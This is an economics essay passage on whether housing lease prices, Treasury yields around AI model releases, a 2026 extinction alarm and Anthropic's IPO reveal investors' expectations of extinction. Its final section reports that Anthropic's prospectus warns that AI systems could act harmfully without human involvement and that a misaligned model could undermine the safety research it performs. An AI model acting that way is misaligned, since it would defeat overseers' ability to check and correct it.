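Researchers agree less about Singapore. In *How do Households Discount over Centuries*, Fesselmeyer, Liu and Salvo (2017) found that new private apartments with 825 to 986 years left on their leases cost 4–6% less than new freehold ones. The published version, *Declining discount rates in Singapore's market for privately developed apartments* (2022), explains the price differences with discount rates that fall to between 0.5% and 1.5% a year by year 400. A summary from the National University of Singapore gives their rate for the first century as 2.5–4%.

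A 5% gap after 900 years is surprisingly large. If a constant discount rate explained it, r − g would have to be about 0.33%, and the gap on a 99-year lease would be 72%, several times what anyone has found. So either buyers discount the far future at a much lower rate than the next century, or some of them pay a few percent more simply because a property is labelled freehold.

The best evidence on the second possibility comes from a test for bubbles. A bubble rests only on the hope of resale, and a known final date removes that hope, so a bubble could raise the price of a freehold but not of a 999-year lease. Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel (2016), in *No-Bubble Condition*, looked for this difference in 7.6 million sales of houses in England and Wales from 1995 to 2013. Leases with over 700 years left sold for within 0.1% of the freehold price, and the data rule out a bubble of more than 1.1%.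 They found no sign of a bubble even in central London, or in the years when older statistical tests had detected one.

So English and Welsh buyers don't pay noticeably more for the word "freehold", which supports the view that shorter leases sell for less than freeholds because they end sooner. In Singapore, the same test gives a gap of 1.3%, but the margin of error is about 7 points either way, so the result is consistent with the 4–6% that Fesselmeyer and colleagues found. Singaporeans may well attach some prestige to a freehold that the English don't.

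The bubble test gives no information about extinction. At a net discount rate of 1.9%, all the rents after year 700 add about 50 pence to the price of a £300,000 house, so whether buyers expect humanity to last that long has no visible effect on the price.

### A steady danger

Extinction risk should affect the gap on a 99-year lease more. A yearly hazard δ that lasts for ever adds δ to buyers' discount rate, just as it does to the interest rate:

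gap = e^(−(r − g + δ)T)

Adding a constant hazard of 1% a year cuts the predicted price gap between 99-year leases and freeholds from about 15% to about 6%. For leases with 150 to 300 years left, it cuts the predicted gap from about 1.4% to 0.15%, while the observed gap is 3%.

This limits the steady hazard that buyers could have had in mind, because the 1.9% already includes any allowance they make for extinction. δ can't be more than 1.9% a year unless all their other reasons for discounting distant rents, net of rent growth, add up to less than zero. If buyers did fear a 1% hazard, impatience and the ordinary risks of owning property could account for only 0.9% between them, which is possible but would make these buyers remarkably patient. If the 5% gap that Fesselmeyer and colleagues found is the value of rents after year 900, the limit drops to about a third of a percent.

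A smaller extinction hazard would be hard to detect in lease prices. A hazard of 0.1% a year, or roughly a one in ten chance of extinction within a century, would reduce the price discount on a 99-year lease from 15.2% to 13.8%. The estimates for England, Wales and Singapore differ from one another by more than those 1.4 percentage points.

Dispossession has the same effect as extinction here, as it does for shares, so the ceiling applies to the sum of the yearly chances of extinction and general dispossession. But a legal change that affected only one side could shrink the gap without anyone becoming more worried about the future, as would happen if buyers expected a government to turn leases into freeholds for free.

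Buyers in these two countries have had little reason to fear either. The oldest lease to change hands in the English and Welsh records used for the bubble test dates from 1555, and the oldest in Singapore from 1827, when it was a British trading post. Property survived in these places, as it did in those with the longest stock market records.

### A danger in the next few decades

People who worry about AI usually expect the danger to come within a few decades and to be much smaller afterwards, if anyone survives. Suppose there is a 50% chance of extinction in year 10 and no danger before or after. The table splits the £300,000 flat into the rents from three periods, with r − g at 1.9%:

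| | No danger | 1% a year for ever | 50% chance in year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents in the first 10 years | £52,000 | £49,500 | £52,000 |
| Rents from then to year 99 | £202,500 | £136,000 | £101,000 |
| Rents after year 99 | £45,500 | £11,000 | £23,000 |
| Price of the freehold | £300,000 | £196,500 | £176,000 |
| Gap on a 99-year lease | 15% | 6% | 13% |

The one-off danger halves the value of all rents after year 10. These include the rents after year 99 and most of the rents covered by the 99-year lease, so the percentage gap between the prices of the two leases barely changes. The rents from the first ten years keep their full value, but they make up too little of the price to matter much. If the danger came tomorrow, it would halve the value of all the rents and leave the percentage gap unchanged, just as it does for any two claims that pay on the same date.

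In general, if the chance of extinction is p and it comes in year t, before the lease ends, the formula becomes:

gap = (1 − p) × e^(−(r − g)T) ÷ (1 − p × e^(−(r − g)t))

The same 50% chance of extinction would lower the gap to 10.6% if it came in year 30, and to 9.4% if it came in year 50. A single risk in year 10 would have to be about 90% to lower the gap as much as a steady risk of 1% a year. If buyers saw a 50% chance of extinction within ten years, the gap would fall from 15% to 13%, and someone who assumed a steady risk would infer that buyers put it at about 0.16% a year.

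The price gap between 99-year and 999-year leases is therefore nearly useless for detecting the kind of danger most people have in mind when they discuss AI. It suits a hazard that lasts for centuries, such as asteroid impacts, but the usual estimates of that risk are far too low to show up in the gap.

The price of the freehold does react, falling by 41% in the example. People would notice a drop that large, but they would struggle to identify its cause. Economists still argue about why British house prices rose by 86% after inflation between 2000 and 2007. Comparing the freehold with a lease that ends before the danger would help more. A ten-year lease would cost 17% of the freehold price without the danger and 30% with it. Hardly anyone buys a ten-year lease on a flat, so the nearest equivalent is the ratio of yearly rents to house prices, which also changes whenever interest rates do.

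### What else affects the gap

English leases often run past their stated end date. Since 1993, most leaseholders who have lived in their flat for two years have had the right to buy another 90 years, at a price that a tribunal sets if the two sides can't agree. Giglio and colleagues report that tribunals have tended to favour leaseholders, although a case can cost tens of thousands of pounds. A right to buy more years cheaply raises the price of a lease and narrows the gap between leasehold and freehold prices, so buyers may value the distant rents even more than the gap suggests.

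Nobody knows how large this effect is. Leasehold Knowledge Partnership's *Is the Bank of England pandering to freeholders over punitive lease valuations* reports that some valuers think the right to extend might add 10% to a lease's value, and calls the figure hard to justify. At 10%, a lease that sells for 85% of the freehold price would sell for about 77% without the right. The true gap would then be 23% and the net discount rate about 1.5%, which would also lower the ceiling on a steady hazard. Bracke and colleagues chose sales from before 1993 partly to avoid this problem. Leaseholders in Singapore have no legal right to extend, yet the gaps there are similar, so renewal rights can't be the main reason why long-run discount rates look low.

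Reform could make future English prices less informative. The Government Actuary's Department's *Leasehold Reform*, written for the housing ministry, examines the deferment rate, the discount rate that valuers use to calculate what a freeholder loses when a lease is extended. If the law fixed this rate at 5%, the housing after year 99 would cost a leaseholder less than 1% of the freehold price. Almost any buyer would then be willing to buy a lease and extend it, so the gap between leasehold and freehold prices would shrink towards that 1%, whatever buyers thought about the next century.

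Short leases are also hard to finance. Lecture slides by Giglio and colleagues list the rules of six British lenders, several of which require at least 30 years left on the lease when the mortgage ends. In the slides' simple model, a home loses part of its usefulness once the lease is too short to borrow against. If it loses a fifth for the last 60 years of the lease, and r − g is the conventional 5.8%, a 99-year lease should sell for about 2.3% less than a freehold, and a 150-year lease for about 0.1% less. Difficulty getting a mortgage can therefore explain a small part of the gap on a 99-year lease, and almost none of it on longer ones.

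A more serious difficulty is that nobody can sell houses short. Someone who thinks housing after year 99 is worthless can buy the lease and save £45,000, but she can't bet against the people who pay that much extra for a freehold. Buyers who expect a long future may therefore choose freeholds, while the rest choose leases. Only about 30% of the flats that Giglio and colleagues studied were freeholds or had over 700 years left. If buyers sorted themselves perfectly, the price gap would depend on a buyer who cared more about the distant future than roughly 70% of the others did. Surveys show the two groups of owners are alike in income, age and number of children, but don't measure how long they expect civilisation to last.

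Resale can add to this effect, because optimistic buyers, like noise traders, can count on the next generation of buyers to be optimistic too. The bubble paper by Giglio and colleagues includes a model of this without short selling. In that model, if the interest rate is 5% and optimistic buyers overestimate the next payment by 1%, the price is 25% above what even they think the asset is worth to someone who keeps it. Long-lived assets offer more chances to resell, so some of the premium for a freehold could come from this optimism.

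### Whether owners who will die price distant rents

Most buyers presumably never think about year 100, and they may just follow convention. EdgeProp's *Cushman & Wakefield moots revised leasehold table* describes a 70-year-old table that determines what developers in Singapore pay to top up a lease. The table reflects a discount rate of about 3%. For one apartment block with 51 years left on its lease, the payment was S$201.4 million. It would have been 77% lower at the 6% rate that the property firm Cushman & Wakefield prefers.

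But a 3% rate implies a gap of only about 5% on a 99-year lease, less than half of what Singapore's buyers accept, so they aren't simply copying the table. England doesn't seem to have a settled convention to copy. When Giglio and colleagues informally asked people in the market how large the gaps were, the answers varied widely, with several valuers guessing too low and several home buyers guessing too high.

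Buyers can price a 99-year lease roughly right without looking more than a couple of decades ahead. Someone in Singapore who buys one and plans to move in 20 years can check what leases with 79 years left sell for now. Those sell for about 24% less than freeholds, while a new 99-year lease sells for about 12% less, so the buyer can estimate how much value the lease will lose and offer less for it today. The buyers of those 79-year leases can make the same comparison with leases that have even less time left.

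The lease evidence shows that people pay substantial sums for rents they will not live to collect. It is the best evidence that the chain of resale works over a century, and it counts strongly against the idea that markets ignore everything beyond their investors' lifetimes. It doesn't show why people pay, since love of grandchildren and the hope of a good resale price would produce the same price gap between 99-year and 999-year leases.

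Home buyers also seem to react to news of a future danger. The climate paper by Giglio and colleagues covers house sales in Florida, New Jersey and the Carolinas, and identifies the homes that would flood if the sea rose by six feet. It measures local buyers' attention to the risk by how often property advertisements mention things like hurricanes and flood zones. When these mentions double, the at-risk homes lose about 2.4% of their value compared with others in the same postal area. Their rents don't fall, so the homes haven't become less pleasant to live in, and buyers must be worrying about later years.

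Those later years might be soon, because a hurricane can flood a house next summer. In New Jersey, mentions of the risk nearly tripled between 2011 and 2013, around the time of Hurricane Sandy. The long-run danger from the sea can't have grown that much in two years, so prices followed attention at least as much as risk.

Buyers can see how much flood risk lowers a home's price by comparing similar houses on higher and lower ground, and how much a shorter lease does by comparing similar flats whose leases differ by 20 years. They can't do this for extinction risk, because extinction would affect every home at once and so there is no less exposed home to use for comparison.

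## Market reactions to AI news and to warnings of extinction

Even without a less exposed asset for comparison, researchers can compare days with AI news to other days. If investors think AI could transform the economy or end it, news about AI should move long-term bond yields. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell around the releases of major AI models. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) would predict a rise if the news led investors to expect transformative AI sooner.

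### Bond yields around 30 model releases

The study covers flagship models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to December 2025. The models came out on 30 different dates, 16 of them in 2025. On average, US Treasury yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and they stayed lower for about six weeks after a release. Inflation-linked yields fell too. A fall of 0.1 points raises the price of a bond that makes a single payment in 20 years by about 2%. (MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*, an article about an earlier version, says that bond prices fell, but a falling yield means a rising price.)

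Any one release can coincide with other news. GPT-4 and the first Claude model, for example, came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Andrews and Farboodi therefore checked how often chance would produce such falls. They drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and repeated the calculation for each set. In a second test, they kept the release dates and shifted the yield series forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days.

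They also used Metaculus to judge what kind of news each release was. Forecasters there predict when a single AI system will pass a demanding set of tests of conversation, robotics and knowledge. Their median date moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. The table gives the probability of changes at least as large as the real ones if releases had no effect on yields, after a correction for testing many bonds at once:

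| Releases | Random dates, 15 trading days either side | Random dates, 30 days either side | Shifted yields, 15 days | Shifted yields, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 4% | 13% | 8% | 15% |
| 17 with an earlier forecast | 0.7% | 4% | 3% | 12% |
| 13 with a later forecast | 98% | 74% | 100% | 100% |

(The shifted-yield test leaves out the last eight releases, because it needs about 200 days of data after each one.)

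The evidence of an effect on yields is fairly strong for releases that made forecasters expect AI sooner, and there is no sign of an effect for the others. Larger shifts toward an earlier forecast date tended to go with larger falls in yields within 15 days of a release, but this relationship was much weaker over 30 days.

There was still a fall when Andrews and Farboodi dropped any one, two or three releases, and when they controlled for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news. But the releases are close together. Thirty windows of 61 trading days total 1,830 days, and the whole period has only about 800, so a typical day falls within more than two windows. Andrews and Farboodi assume that every release has the same effect and that overlapping effects add up, which can't be exactly right.

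Yields also start to fall two or three weeks before a release. This may be partly because some outsiders see models early. The evaluation group METR, for example, had access to GPT-4.5 a week before its release. Rumours may explain the rest of the fall, or something else may have been moving yields at the time.

It is also strange that yields didn't rise when a release disappointed forecasters. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases weren't disappointments. Another Metaculus question is whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040. Around the 13 supposedly bad releases, the forecast probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points around the good ones. However, that forecast was already above 95% by late 2023, so nearly all of this evidence comes from the first few releases.

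### What the fall means in a simple model

Andrews and Farboodi calculated what investors would have to believe if one household represented everybody. They used forward rates, the interest rates that today's bond prices imply for lending between two future dates. The rates they used are for inflation-linked lending that starts in year 10 and ends between years 11 and 20.

In the model, a change in expected growth moves all of these rates by the same amount. So does a change in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome after which assets no longer matter. Greater uncertainty about AI's effect on growth lowers the rates for longer loans more, because an error in a growth rate compounds. The rates all fell by about the same amount around releases, so uncertainty seems to have played little part. Compared with ordinary dates, the fall was 0.098 percentage points per release, which leaves:

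change in yearly chance of an extreme outcome + γ × change in expected growth = −0.098 points

With a γ of 2, the average release could have lowered expected growth by 0.049 points a year and left the chance of an extreme outcome alone. Or it could have lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points and left growth alone. Since the model can't tell extinction from complete abundance, these combinations would all produce the same fall in yields:

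| Change in yearly chance of extinction | Change in yearly chance of abundance | Change in expected yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | −0.049 points |
| −0.098 points | None | None |
| None | −0.098 points | None |
| +0.1 points | −0.198 points | None |
| +0.1 points | None | −0.099 points |

In the last two rows, investors become more afraid of extinction and yields still fall.

If the second row measured fear of doom, investors would have felt safer each time a lab released a more capable model, and mostly when the release led forecasters to expect general AI sooner. That would be odd, and so would the total. Thirty falls of 0.098 points add up to about 2.9 points, and a probability can't go below zero. Unless other news kept raising their fears, investors must have started in 2022 by putting the yearly chance of doom at 2.9% or more from year 10 onwards. That chance alone would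 have added about two points to the 30-year real interest rate, which was only 1.6% at the end of that year.

Lower expected growth isn't a much more convincing explanation. Thirty releases would have cut expected yearly growth by about 1.5 percentage points, which is most of the normal growth rate in rich countries. Real yields also rose over the whole period, so other forces must have pushed them up by more than the releases pushed them down.

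Changing odds of an extreme outcome can't fully explain the market reactions. Around AI releases, long-dated ordinary bonds gained value relative to inflation-linked bonds maturing on the same date. A change in extinction risk wouldn't cause this, because it would affect both prices by the same proportion.

### Explanations that fit optimistic investors

MIT Sloan quotes Andrews as saying that he had thought growth expectations might rise and found the fall in yields "very, very surprising". Farboodi suggested that investors might expect AI to displace workers or to benefit entrepreneurs at everyone else's expense, though she had no specific evidence for either. Caleb Maresca's model, described in the abstract on Marginal Revolution, uses a similar mechanism. The 0.049 points could then be a fall in the consumption growth that buyers of safe bonds expect for themselves, while total consumption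 grows faster than before.

Andrews and Farboodi also discuss a 2026 model by Ricardo Caballero, in which interest rates can fall even if nobody expects to get poorer. An AI boom makes shareholders richer, and rich households save a larger part of what they have. Their extra saving lowers rates, which helps keep share prices and AI investment high.

Both explanations depend on large gains for the owners of risky assets. The earlier version of the study, covering 15 releases, found modest rises in the S&P 500, according to MIT Sloan. In the version covering 30, neither the S&P 500 nor shares in the chipmaker Nvidia did noticeably better than on random dates. This result is slight evidence against both explanations, but share prices vary so much that an average gain of 2% would be hard to tell from chance.

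The US government could also gain from AI. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig, argues that faster growth makes Treasury bonds safer because tax revenue responds to growth much more than spending does. The paper cites official rules of thumb under which, if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year slower for a decade, revenue would fall by $572 billion and mandatory spending by only $43 billion.

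Kung and Paron estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of a $32 trillion debt and could lower ordinary Treasury yields by about 0.7 points. The ten-year yield fell by 0.066 points in the three days around the 17 releases they discuss. On these figures, investors would have had to raise their growth forecasts by only about 0.01 percentage points to produce that fall. Kung and Paron warn that Congress might give the extra revenue away, as it did with the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003.

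If investors had come to see Treasury bonds as safer, credit default swaps, which insure against a US default, should have become cheaper. Andrews and Farboodi find no clear change in their price around releases. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the swaps mostly reflect disputes over the debt limit and don't pay out when inflation erodes a bond's value. The fall in inflation-linked yields is a bigger problem, since those bonds already protect their owners from inflation. Good news about AI should also lead companies to borrow and invest more, which would raise rates, so whatever lowered yields must have outweighed that effect.

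### Models that anyone can download

Almost all the models in the main study are closed, meaning that customers can use them only through the company that made them. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. His sample has 24 closed releases and 23 open ones. These are the changes in yields from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after it, in percentage points:

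| | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| 30-year Treasury yield | −0.13 to −0.18 | +0.11 to +0.15 |
| 30-year inflation-linked yield | −0.07 to −0.10 | +0.07 to +0.09 |

Björkegren finds that the average effect across all the releases is close to zero. If the simple model is right, investors may not have changed their minds much about growth, doom or abundance around AI releases as a whole.

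Neither capability nor country of origin explains the difference in yields, though open models tend to be less capable than closed ones and many are Chinese. Metaculus forecasts shifted by similar amounts around both kinds of release. The rise in yields after open releases is less certain than the fall after closed ones, and in some of his tests it is hard to distinguish from chance.

Fear of extinction seems to explain at most part of these results. It should move ordinary and inflation-linked yields by the same amount, but ordinary yields moved nearly twice as far, so close to half of their movement seems to come from expected inflation. Someone who believes that open models are dangerous, because users can remove their safeguards, might attribute the rest to fear of extinction, since yields rise when a dangerous model comes out and fall when a safer one does. The rest could also reflect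 hopes that open models will spread growth more widely, or extra borrowing by companies that want to run the models on their own computers.

### The alarm of September 2026

Model releases mainly show investors what AI can do. In September 2026, public attention turned to whether AI would kill everyone. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%.

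If every investor had gone from seeing no danger of extinction to seeing a 10% chance of it over ten years, the ten-year real interest rate should have risen by about a percentage point. If only people with a tenth of the world's wealth had changed their minds, it should have risen by about 0.1 points, and a move of that size can happen in an ordinary week.

Well-informed investors may not have learned anything new. Axios points out that prominent figures in AI had been giving similar odds for years, including Geoffrey Hinton, who estimated 10–20%. If professional traders already knew this and the public didn't, the alarm could move prices only as ordinary savers changed their plans, which would take much longer than a few days.

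Shares did fall on Monday 14 September, but reporters linked the fall to different news. Over the weekend, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay arguing that AI companies should slow down for safety reasons, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had endorsed the idea. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) gives these closing figures:

| Market | 14 September 2026 |
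|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −0.48% |
| Nasdaq | −0.56% |
| Technology shares in the S&P 500 | −1.67% |
| Communication services shares in the S&P 500 | +2.79% |
| 30-year Treasury yield | Rose to 5.38% |

(CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) reports a 1% slide in the Nasdaq, about twice the fall at the close.)

The S&P's fall was smaller than its average daily move between 1941 and 1987. Even if fear of imminent extinction had caused the whole fall, investors would have raised their estimate of its probability by only about half a percentage point.

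Nvidia's shares fell by more than 3% while those of Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose, which suggests another cause. Roytburg (2026) explains in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* that investors were separating companies that need AI spending to continue from those that could profit by cutting it. Extinction would destroy the profits of both groups, so despite the article's title, these investors were betting on a slowdown.

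The rise in the 30-year yield is consistent with fear of extinction, but investors had several other reasons to sell bonds. Xinhua mentions worries about inflation, oil at over $105 a barrel after Saudi Arabia shut a pipeline, and an 88% market-implied chance that the Federal Reserve would raise rates that Wednesday. The direction of the move is also a poor guide, because a warning from the heads of two AI companies makes the danger seem greater, while a promise to slow down makes it seem smaller.

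The VIX, an index of expected share price volatility over the next 30 days, wouldn't show whether investors fear extinction. It is calculated from the prices of options relative to safe bonds that pay at about the same time. A greater fear of extinction within those 30 days would lower both prices by the same proportion, so it would cancel out. The VIX could still rise if investors expected others to panic, or if they feared strict new laws.

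Andrews and Farboodi needed 30 releases to detect a change in yields of about 0.1 percentage points, and they can't say what caused it. A single warning, in a month with an oil shock and a Federal Reserve meeting, could have changed investors' beliefs about extinction considerably or not at all, and market prices would not show which.

### Extinction risk in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock market listing on 26 October. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the prospectus tells investors AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside the company share this concern. The prospectus warns that AI systems could act harmfully on a large scale without human involvement. It also says that Anthropic's models do a growing part of its safety research, so a misaligned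 model could undermine that work, and that the company may become less able to measure how well aligned its models are.

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the risk section of Anthropic's prospectus has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus. Most of the section concerns dangers other than extinction. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that existential risk gets only brief mentions and that the company plays down the danger.

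Companies list risks in a prospectus partly because shareholders can sue over the ones they leave out, so the length of a warning doesn't show how probable the risk is. Nobody can sue after an extinction, so these warnings protect a company legally only in disasters that shareholders survive. Nolan quotes the prospectus as warning of one such disaster, a catastrophic AI incident that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover. Shareholders could live through that incident and see the claims bankrupt the company.

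Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the warnings. The company sold them at $83 each, above the expected range, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). It raised $81.3 billion, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls a record. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed their first day at just over $97, up 17%, while American share indexes hit seven-month lows.

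Buyers could have taken the danger seriously and still paid $97. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10–25%. Suppose one investor is certain that humanity will survive and values a share at $97. Another sees a 25% chance that everyone will die before the company pays its shareholders anything, but values the share at $129 otherwise. Both would pay $97. A fund manager with the second investor's beliefs might pay even more because, like Thiel's, she can only move her clients' money between assets. Some buyers may also want AI shares as protection against losing their jobs to AI, as in Chen's model.

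Anthropic's share price may be more informative about dangers that would hurt Anthropic but spare other companies. Nolan lists possible nationalisation among the political risks in the prospectus. If investors grew more afraid that the government would seize Anthropic without compensation, its shares should fall relative to others. Comparing Anthropic's share price with OpenAI's could help to separate a danger to one company from a danger to the whole industry, but Xinhua reports that OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027.
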